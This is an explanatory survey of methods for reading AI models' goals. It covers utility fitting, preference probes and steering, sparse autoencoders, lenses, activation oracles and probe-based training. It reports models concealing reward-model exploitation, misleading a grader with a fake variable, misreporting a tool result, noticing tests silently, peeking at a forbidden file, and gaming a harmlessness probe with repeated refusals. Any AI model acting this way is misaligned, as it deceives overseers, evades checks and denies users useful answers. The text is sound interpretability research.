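This network was unusually easy to reverse engineer. It applies the same weights to every square, so an explanation of how it handles one square largely covers the whole board. Many of its channels also have a single, recognisable meaning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on it, which re-express activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers use these on language models, whose individual units often respond to many unrelated things. In this network,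 the features showed nothing that single channels didn't, and they predicted the player's moves less accurately than the channels did.

More than a fifth of the Sokoban network's channels are still unlabelled, and GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that crossed grids, has more than 15,000 times as many parameters as that network. Reverse engineering the language model might not take proportionally more work, since large networks also repeat similar parts, and someone interested in goals needn't explain everything. But it has no channel whose squares line up with the squares of its grid, and its possible goals are far more varied than a Sokoban player's.

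Most work on other agents has explained less about how each one works. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in an agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) cites a study that reverse-engineers the memory of DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment, but explaining the agent's choices would require understanding its other parts too.

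Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This agent had to sort shapes into buckets under one of two hidden rules. It typically tried one rule and switched to the other if the game rejected its move. One feature became active when the agent opened by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move worked about half the time, as expected from a guess between two rules.

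Tan and colleagues selected features that were each at least 80% reliable as signs of a shape or bucket. At least one of them was active in every decision involving the relevant bucket and in 79% of those involving the relevant shape. Together, though, they gave many false alarms. When any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time. These features show what the agent is doing, but not how the network computes its choice or what makes one result better than another.

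Automation could reduce the labour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to find circuits, the small sets of connections responsible for particular behaviours. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the program found circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on. But a separate search for each behaviour did better on the size of the circuits and the resources needed to find them. The program also needs someone to specify a behaviour first, and people still have to work out what the circuit does.

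Explanations of language models also often have a narrower scope. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a detailed study of one of Anthropic's Claude models explains the model's behaviour only on the prompts examined, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to any input. Knowing what an agent would choose in a situation it has never met requires a weight-based explanation, and researchers have so far achieved this only for small networks or small parts of larger ones.

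## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices and sought in their activations

Researchers can look for a language model's utilities by asking it to choose between hundreds of outcomes, fitting a utility function to its answers, and training a probe to find those utilities in its activations. This doesn't require tracing the model's choices step by step through its weights. Such probes predict the fitted utilities well, and in one model researchers used a probe to control almost every choice between two tasks. However, the utilities depend on how the researchers word the question and which character the model is playing.

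### A mean and a spread for every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models don't always answer the same way twice, so they asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order.

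They then fitted a random-utility model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a spread σ (the standard deviation), and

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the curve fitted to the monkeys' choices. Suppose that a kayak has a mean of 1.1 and a spread of 0.8, while a parrot has a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.6. These made-up figures give

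(1.1 − 0.3) ÷ √(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.8

and Φ(0.8) is about 79%, so the model should choose the kayak in about 16 of 20 trials. A computer adjusts all the means and spreads until the predicted percentages come as close as possible to the observed ones.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to only 8,965 of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that they had rarely compared. They tested the fit on other pairs.

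Ramsey and von Neumann used gambles to measure the distance between two utilities. Here the distance comes from how often the model changes its choice between the same two options, so a model that always chose the same way would give only a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 0.6 and nothing has a utility of −1, the gamble should have a utility of −0.2. More capable models gave gambles utilities closer to the expected value, so the two ways of measuring distance agreed better in those models.

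### Coherent choices

The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's more frequent choice in 92.0% of the test pairs, compared with 50.3% when the researchers fitted utilities to random answers. Across the models, accuracy rose with scores on a general-knowledge exam (a correlation of 0.76). The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples tested, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would make 25% of triples circular on average.

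The utilities also predicted some answers outside the A-or-B format. In one test, the researchers asked a model which painting it would save from a museum fire and compared its answer with the utilities they had fitted for the paintings. On questions like this, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Comparing the models' choices with random answers is a weak test of this, because many of the choices are easy. Almost anyone would prefer a new horse to a devastating asteroid impact, for example. A model with no preferences of its own that answered as it expected most people to would also make coherent and predictable choices.

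Some of the results fit this explanation. The utilities of larger models resemble each other more, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of a simulated panel of US citizens on 73.2% of pairs before it was trained to do so. Models can also produce utilities for other people. When a model played American politicians, the utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. A network that can predict Sanders's choices could also predict those of the average person.

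Coherent answers to a questionnaire don't show that a model acts on common opinion wherever it has a choice. If it did, common opinion would be a good description of what it wants.

The fitted utilities also mix the value of means with the value of ends. In one experiment, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out. If promotion has a utility of 1 and burnout 0, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. The utilities of more capable models followed this pattern more closely. The 0.7 for working hard is therefore a value in the reinforcement-learning sense, like Miriam's 10 for being vaccinated.

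### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most widely discussed results are the exchange rates, which compare amounts of different things. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of lives:

utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 1.15 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese life then has a utility of 1.15, since ln(1) = 0. Saving N American lives has the same utility when 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15, so N = e^2.3, or about 10.

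That is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. They call such preferences morally concerning and note that the same model may deny them when asked directly.

Because of the logarithm, a modest change in utility can turn a shocking exchange rate into a nearly equal one. If the gap between the two curves were 0.25 instead of 1.15, the rate would fall from 10 to e^0.5, or about 1.6.

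### Good news or a decision

A reader who reran the experiment with the released code suspected that the models didn't interpret the question as a choice about whom to save. The original options said only that a number of people survived a terminal illness, so choosing one option didn't imply that the people in the other died. The reader rewrote each option to state who would live and who would die. With the new wording, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist life to 1.4. The ranking of lives in Nigeria, Japan and the United States didn't change.

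Mazeika replied that the original question was meant to measure how good a piece of news is relative to what the model already believes, and that the new wording describes different states of the world. This defends the method but makes it harder to interpret the answers as the value the model places on each life. News that an American has survived malaria, for example, also reveals that an American caught it, which is unusual and could mean an outbreak. Someone who valued all lives equally might reasonably be happier to hear that a Nigerian had survived.

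The word "you" has the same problem. In a smaller test by the same reader, GPT-4o-mini valued years of healthy life for "you" much more when the question didn't say that "you" were an AI assistant. The apparent selfishness may come partly from answering as if "you" were a person.

Mazeika also acknowledged that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. He suggested that quick and considered answers might reveal different values, like a person's gut reactions and reflective judgments. The same difficulty arose with the student who preferred one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

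### Ties, answer formats and labels

A model that values two outcomes equally still has to pick one if the only permitted answers are "A" and "B". Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared.

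A defender can reply that random-utility models allow for ties, since an indifferent model should pick each option about half the time. GPT-4o might also choose the midpoint because it was trained to treat ranking nationalities as unacceptable, much as the polite dinner guest says he likes small apples. And a tie-break couldn't explain why a model chose one life over nine. But the news interpretation might explain that choice, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the model values lives unequally.

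Models' choices can also depend on the order of the options. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option came first. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, its preference was consistent across both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference and average over both orders, which counts it as a 50% preference for each option. This averaging made the utilities fit better for many models.

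The better fit justifies the averaging, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent. A bias towards "A" would have the same effect if it outweighed weak preferences but not strong ones. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000, and the averaged answers would hide that preference.

Khan and colleagues found that other details of the format matter too, though not equally for every preference. On survey questions about values, listing the answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When models rated cover letters that expressed different cultural values, asking for reasons first shifted the ratings for long-term or short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted those for attitudes to hierarchy by only 0.015.

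Mazeika and colleagues tested their method's robustness by translating the questions into other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long programming tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated throughout. That is good evidence for the broad ranking, but a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even if the small gaps between utilities change, and the exchange rates depend on those gaps.

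In a later test of newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most among several groups defined by immigration and "illegal aliens" second least, though the two phrases describe the same people. If the model's answers depended on the outcome rather than the words, the two should have had nearly the same utility.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The models choose, for example, which of two people or countries they would rather see gain influence. The dashboard scores each of several wordings separately, so readers can check whether a ranking depends on the wording. The models give a brief reason before they choose, but the Center for AI Safety turns off their longer reasoning. It also discards refusals, so if a model usually declines to compare two people, its score for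 them is based on the few answers it gave.

### Finding the utilities in the activations

These utilities were only fitted to the models' choices. To look for them inside the models, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of three Llama models as they processed descriptions of single outcomes. The probes estimated the mean and spread of each outcome's utility, and the researchers used these estimates to predict the model's choices. The predictions were little better than guessing for the 1-billion-parameter model, but nearly as accurate as those from the directly fitted utilities for the 70-billion-parameter model.

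This shows that the larger model's activations contain enough information to rank the outcomes. It is weaker evidence that the smaller model lacks such a representation, because smaller models answered less consistently and part of what the probe had to predict was therefore noise.

The probe's success also does not show that the model uses this information to choose. The model's activations must encode the meaning of the text, and anyone who understands "an asteroid impacts Earth" can tell that most people would dislike it. The probe may have learned to recognise outcomes that people generally like, in which case it resembles the probe on unit B in the toy network.

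Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities by training it on new answers. They asked a larger model to play panels of six citizens, with backgrounds taken from US census data, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the panels' preferences. Llama's agreement with the panels' majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on pairs it hadn't trained on. This doesn't test whether the state that the probe reads drives the model's choices.

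### Separating preference from content

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* to address that question. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, two models that anyone can download, choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, programming, fiction and harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the activations at the end of each task's description.

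On new tasks, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It fell only to 0.83 and 0.87 when the researchers left a whole topic out of training, so the probes had learned more than which topics each model tends to choose.

To find out how well a task's content alone could predict the utilities, they trained another probe on a text encoder, a separate network that converts text into numbers and doesn't choose between tasks. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately than the probes on the models' own activations, and the gap was wider for topics left out of training.

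A better way to separate preference from content is to change the model's preferences without changing the task. When the researchers told the models that they adored or hated cheese, the probes' scores for tasks about cheese changed along with the models' choices (a correlation of about 0.95). They also told Gemma to play an evil character and compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. The table shows the average score for the harmful tasks minus the average for the harmless ones.

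| Probe trained on | Ordinary assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe on Gemma's activations ranked the harmless tasks higher for the assistant and the harmful ones higher for the evil character, although it was trained only on the assistant's choices. The text encoder's probe, given the same instructions, ranked the harmless tasks higher for both. This contrast is some of the best evidence that the probe on Gemma tracks what the model currently favours and not just what people generally approve of.

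However, the encoder is an imperfect control, because its probe did reverse its scores for true and false statements when the instructions said to lie. A reversal therefore doesn't always require a representation of preference, and the result for the evil character is convincing only because the encoder didn't produce it.

### Pushing choices from 1% to 99%

While Gemma was choosing between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues then added the probe's pattern of weights to its activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, a technique called steering. The pattern they added or subtracted was at most 6% of the typical size of the activations. At that maximum, Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they steered against it and about 99% of the time when they steered toward it. Random patterns of the same size had no effect.

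The effect was about as strong when one task was harmful and the other harmless. After seeing the results, the researchers chose which range of strengths to display, but a swing this large can't depend much on the range they picked. The probe's direction clearly affects Gemma's choices, which nobody had shown for the probes in *Utility Engineering*.

It is less certain whether the direction carries utility. In the random-utility formula, only the difference between two utilities matters, so raising one task's utility should have as much influence as lowering it by the same amount. When the researchers steered just one of two harmless tasks, a strong enough negative push always made Gemma choose the other, while a positive push made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose the steered task. They suggest that Gemma already valued most of these tasks highly and that the signal had reached its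 ceiling. If so, the direction doesn't work as a simple utility scale across its whole range.

Steering along this direction can also override the model's refusal to answer harmful requests, and the same probe distinguishes true statements from false ones. The direction might therefore represent something broader than preference, such as approval or willingness to go along with a request. Willingness and preference are hard to tell apart when the model is choosing which task to do, but easier to separate when it compares outcomes that require no action from it, such as a fall in global poverty.

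A stricter test would measure the push in units of utility. If one task's fitted utility is 0.8 higher than another's, lowering the first task's reading by 0.8 should make the model choose each task half the time. Gilg and colleagues report the push as a fraction of the activations' size, so their result shows that the direction can control the choice, but not that a change in the reading affects the choice as much as an equal change in fitted utility would.

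### When a good probe doesn't steer

The same steering failed on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Each piece of text passes through only some of Qwen's parts, which Gilg and colleagues suggest may interfere with steering at a single layer. Alternatively, the probe may read information that Qwen doesn't use when it chooses.

There is also a mathematical reason why a good probe may be bad for steering. Suppose unit A holds an outcome's utility plus the length of its description, and unit B holds only the length. The best probe computes A − B, which gives the utility exactly. But when an outcome gets better and its description stays the same length, only A changes. Steering along the probe's direction would raise A and lower B, a combination that may rarely occur in the network. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains more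 generally that the best weights for telling two kinds of input apart usually point in a different direction from the difference between their average activations.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives an example in which a direction predicted well but steered poorly. Llama 3.1 8B received conflicting instructions, such as to use bulleted and numbered lists. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases in the activations raised the rate of the intended behaviour only from 13% to 16%, while steering with the average of four separate probes raised it to 53%. In Gemma, too, steering worked best at layer 23, but the probe generalised best at layer 32. So a failed intervention is weaker evidence against a representation than a successful one is for it.

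The successful direction isn't unique either. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that all predicted preferences on familiar kinds of task. When they left one of the five task sources out of the training, the probe's direction turned by up to about 45 degrees, although the fitted utilities for the remaining tasks hardly changed. The direction a probe finds therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose.

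### One direction for several characters

Gemma represents the utilities of whichever character it is playing. The evil character's utilities had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15), but the probe trained on the assistant still predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. This prediction is poor, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but it is informative because a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have given a negative correlation.

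Steering along the assistant's direction also worked under six different character prompts, moving the choice rate from about 5% to about 95% on average. On open-ended questions, the same steering seemed to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, but it didn't make the ordinary assistant evil. Gilg and colleagues argue that the direction doesn't merely represent obedience to the character prompt, because steering could also make the model choose tasks that its assigned character would reject.

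They found no clear sign of an underlying agent whose preferences stay the same whichever character the model plays. A probe trained on the assistant may therefore be reading a representation of the current character's evaluations, though it doesn't work for every character. Probes trained on the assistant and on a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic each predicted almost nothing about the other's preferences.

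## Turning a language model's activations into statements about its goals

The preference probes in Gemma and Qwen scored tasks on a scale that researchers had chosen in advance. Finding an aim that nobody has thought of requires a tool that puts activations into words. Researchers have built dictionaries that split an activation into labelled features, lenses that show which words it makes the model likely to say, and language models that explain it in sentences. These tools have exposed aims that researchers had hidden in test models, but they make mistakes that are hard to catch when nobody knows the right answer.

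### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder, which the Sokoban researchers tried on their network, is itself a small network. It lists the strength of each feature in an activation, then rebuilds the activation from the list. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations. Apart from a constant,

rebuilt activation = strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

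Training adjusts the directions so that the rebuilt activation matches the original while few features are active. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time, for a network that reads chest X-rays. The features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label, such as "chest drain".

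In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dictionary could help reveal a hidden objective. They studied a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The fictional paper listed 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

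An AI agent investigated this model with different sets of tools, and succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Access to the dictionary did not reliably improve the agent's success rate. The agent's reports cited features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier work by Bricken and colleagues in which agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the model's own training data and failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional documents. The successful dictionary may therefore have worked partly by letting the agents search for incriminating training data. That would be little help to an auditor who doesn't have the data.

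### Lenses that show words

In its last step, a language model compares its final activations with a stored pattern for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to activations from an earlier layer. If "tree" gets a high score there, the model may be about to output "tree", although later layers can still change the answer.

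Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures how an activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts (summarized in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). It therefore shows words that the activation disposes the model to say, even if the model never says them. According to Anthropic, once "France" appears in this way, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked these representations, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions, so the model seems to use what the lens detects.

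Researchers have tested on a small scale whether a lens can reveal an aim that a model conceals. Cywiński and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B to play Taboo, in which the model guides the user towards a secret word without saying it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best existing method of looking inside the models, which was based on the logit lens, found the word only 4% of the time. A lens-based method succeeded 52% of the time on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly followed coded instructions.

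Even a lens that works well has a limited vocabulary for describing goals. If it shows "reward", the model may be seeking a reward, expecting one or just reading about one.

### Explainers that answer questions

Karvonen and colleagues also built a more flexible tool, the activation oracle, which is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about that model's activations. The question contains a "?" placeholder for each activation, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", and the researchers insert the activations at these placeholders in an early layer of the oracle. They scale each activation to the length of the oracle's own state at that position, then add it to that state. If the oracle's state is (3, 4), with length 5, and the activation is (0, 10), they add (0, 5) and get (3, 9).

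The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a piece of text, and questions about which words came just before or after the ones that had produced the activations. All the activations came from ordinary models, not from models with a secret.

It nevertheless found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the logit-lens method, and the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The researchers had written two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. A much simpler method, which needs no access to activations, has the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is", written as if the user were speaking. The oracle did at least as well as the best method of this kind on two of three secret-keeping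 tasks, but worse on the third.

Newer oracles read more of the network. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes giving the oracle activations from several layers and training it on text that the model itself wrote. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with two networks, which also start as copies of the model. The first describes an activation in a few paragraphs. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first network for descriptions that make the rebuilding more accurate. The researchers call the pair a natural language autoencoder, and they measure its accuracy as

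fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

For example, if the error were 0.15 and the distance were 0.50, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. The finished pairs reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well on this measure without meaning what it appears to mean, because training could produce a code that the second network can decode but people can't. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

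Using this explainer and conversation with the model, the auditing agent could identify the hidden objective in the Haiku model without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably observed with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found explanations describing the chocolate as an instance of known reward model biases. But an agent that could search the text from the first stage of training often looked for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately, so the explainer added nothing.

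The explainer started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so it had also learned the contents of the fictional paper. Its statements could repeat what it had learned instead of describing the activation. If they came only from what it had learned, the layer should matter little, but an explainer for a later layer often named specific biases and never connected them with reward models. A more direct test would be to give the explainer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and check whether it stops mentioning the biases.

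### What audits of Claude found

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic used these explainers in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing the models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several findings from those audits.

An example from the Mythos Preview system card comes closest to revealing an aim. During training, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described reasoning about a grader and treated the variable as a trick to mislead it, though the model wrote nothing about a grader. The variable's name is suspicious by itself, but the explanations add a hypothesis about whom the model was trying to fool.

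In another case, the explanations made the model's behaviour look more innocent. Auditors asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. The explanations mentioned deception only at the point where the model misreported the tool's result, not before it. The researchers conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis using dictionary features supported part of this account, showing that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool.

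The researchers tested one reading by changing the model's activations. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added random patterns. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the model's choice depended on what it represented about the reward. The result doesn't show that Opus wants reward in general, since the model may have taken the formula as a hint about what its developers wanted.

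The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests. In a test where it could blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 declined without voicing suspicion, but the explanations described a scenario constructed to manipulate it. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those evaluations the model never voiced suspicion. They also counted two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

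This measure is useful for comparing tests, but a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure it is in a test. It also missed some suspicions that the model stated openly, because the 50 points fell elsewhere. Still, the finding matters for any attempt to infer a model's goals from its choices, because a model that recognises a test may choose differently when it thinks the consequences are real.

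### Vague labels and different dictionaries

A feature labelled "deception" may also respond to fiction, surprise or quotation marks. One can test the label by checking how often it is right when the feature is active. The features that Tan and colleagues selected for particular buckets were right only about half the time.

Another check is to compare the passages used to label a direction with those that most strongly activate a random direction. Fel and colleagues did this with a direction in a language model's activations that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. The passages that activated this direction most strongly looked much like those for a random direction, so someone labelling it from those passages could have missed its effect on sycophancy.

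Labels can also be quite accurate. For the X-ray network, Fel and colleagues had a language model pick out features that seemed to mark tubes or drains, without telling it which patients had drains. They used these features to sort X-rays and derived an eight-dimensional space of activations from the result. This space contained almost all of the direction that actually separated X-rays with drains from those without (0.982 on a scale from 0 to 1). A random eight-dimensional space would score about 0.1.

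Two teams can also build different dictionaries for the same model, because each must choose the training text, the number of features and how many can be active at once. One dictionary might represent an activation with a single feature for French wine, while another uses separate features for "France" and "wine", and both could be accurate. To see how much a reading depends on such choices, researchers can train a second dictionary and check whether each feature has a close counterpart. This matters because agents studying the Haiku model found the hidden objective with one dictionary but not with another.

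### Plausible answers that aren't in the activations

Explainers that write sentences can also produce false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks. Its answer was that users choose the code "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which was unrelated to the conversation. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10%. The researchers argue that an unprompted explanation is better evidence than an answer, because a question gives the oracle a cue to guess from.

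*Activation Oracles* acknowledges that its oracles often guess when they should express uncertainty. As a simple check, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options to cancel out any preference for the last one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another approach, sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree. It also cites a finding that about half of oracles' free-text answers are too generic to check.

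An oracle can be right without reading anything about goals, because it might reconstruct the text that the model was processing and answer from that. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by teaching models facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and then giving the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for three open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, against about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered some facts that were not in the prompt, but missed most of them.

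The unprompted explanations also contain false claims. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim also made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

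All these checks compare the explanation with a text that people can read. Nobody can look up whether Mythos Preview intended to fool a grader, and explanations might be more or less accurate about intentions than about Korean history. An explanation that doesn't mention an intention isn't conclusive either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle naming it.

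### Training on a reading

If a probe can detect an unwanted aim, developers could use it to train the aim away. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, did something similar to reduce false statements. Its *Features as Rewards* reports that the probe still worked as a monitor after training. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire extended the approach to cheating, sycophancy and harmful answers in November 2026.

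In a cheating experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A file contained the exact figure, but the model was instructed not to open it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate at which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

The researchers then used a probe that distinguishes forbidden from permitted actions. They scored each attempt relative to others at the same problem, in standard deviations, and subtracted up to 0.4 times the score from the reward. Suppose the model peeks and succeeds at once, for a reward of 1, and its probe score is 1.5. Another attempt succeeds honestly on the second try, for a reward of 0.9, and has a score of −0.5. At full strength, the adjusted rewards are

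peeking: 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4

honest: 0.9 − 0.4 × (−0.5) = 1.1

Peeking nearly disappeared, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems without it. Those solutions may not have been honest, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and the model could learn that instead. But the drop in peeking carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, on which the model had not trained. It peeked at most 0.4% of the time on these puzzles, compared with 99% after ordinary training. A simpler method, discarding every attempt in which the model peeked, worked in only one of three runs.

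Training a model against a probe's reading can make the reading less informative, since a low score may only mean that the probe now misses the cheating. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

Fel and colleagues accept that this happens, but say that it depends on the training method and that researchers can usually fix it by training a new probe. When training could change the activations directly to lower the score, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% (guessing would give 50%). When the score only affected which attempts earned more reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. In both cases, a newly trained probe reached at least 97%. In the sycophancy experiment, the original probe also lost some accuracy, and a new one worked perfectly.

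They don't claim these results will hold with longer training or for the largest models. Booth reports that the models they tested were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. After long training against harmful answers, some models produced moralising passages or repeated refusals, which earned good scores without being useful.

The repair also depends on labelled examples. The researchers could train a new probe for peeking because the forbidden file had a name, which made it easy to label examples with and without peeking. There are no labelled examples of an aim that nobody has identified, so an auditor could neither train a new probe nor tell that the old one had stopped working.

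## Extracting a utility function from a complete description of a brain

Researchers couldn't check whether their explainers were right about Claude's aims, partly because the tools read activations imperfectly. Suppose instead that a perfect scan captured every causal process in a person's brain, and a computer with unlimited power could work out what the person would do in any situation. That behaviour still wouldn't determine what the person wants. Knowing how the brain produces the behaviour narrows the possibilities, but someone still has to decide which brain states count as preferences and which choices count as mistakes.

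### Four explanations of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward and a planner. The reward assigns a number to each action in each situation. Here it stands for what the agent wants, not for a training signal. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the agent's biases and blunders. The result is a policy, a complete list of what the agent does in every situation:

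planner(reward) = policy

The observer knows the whole policy and tries to work back to the planner and the reward.

Suppose Clara takes coffee in the morning, tea in the afternoon and coffee at midnight, after which she lies awake. Here are four explanations, with the reward for coffee before the reward for tea:

| Explanation | Morning | Afternoon | Midnight | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
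| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Takes coffee, tea and coffee, whatever the rewards |
| Bad habit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the drink with the higher reward, except at midnight |

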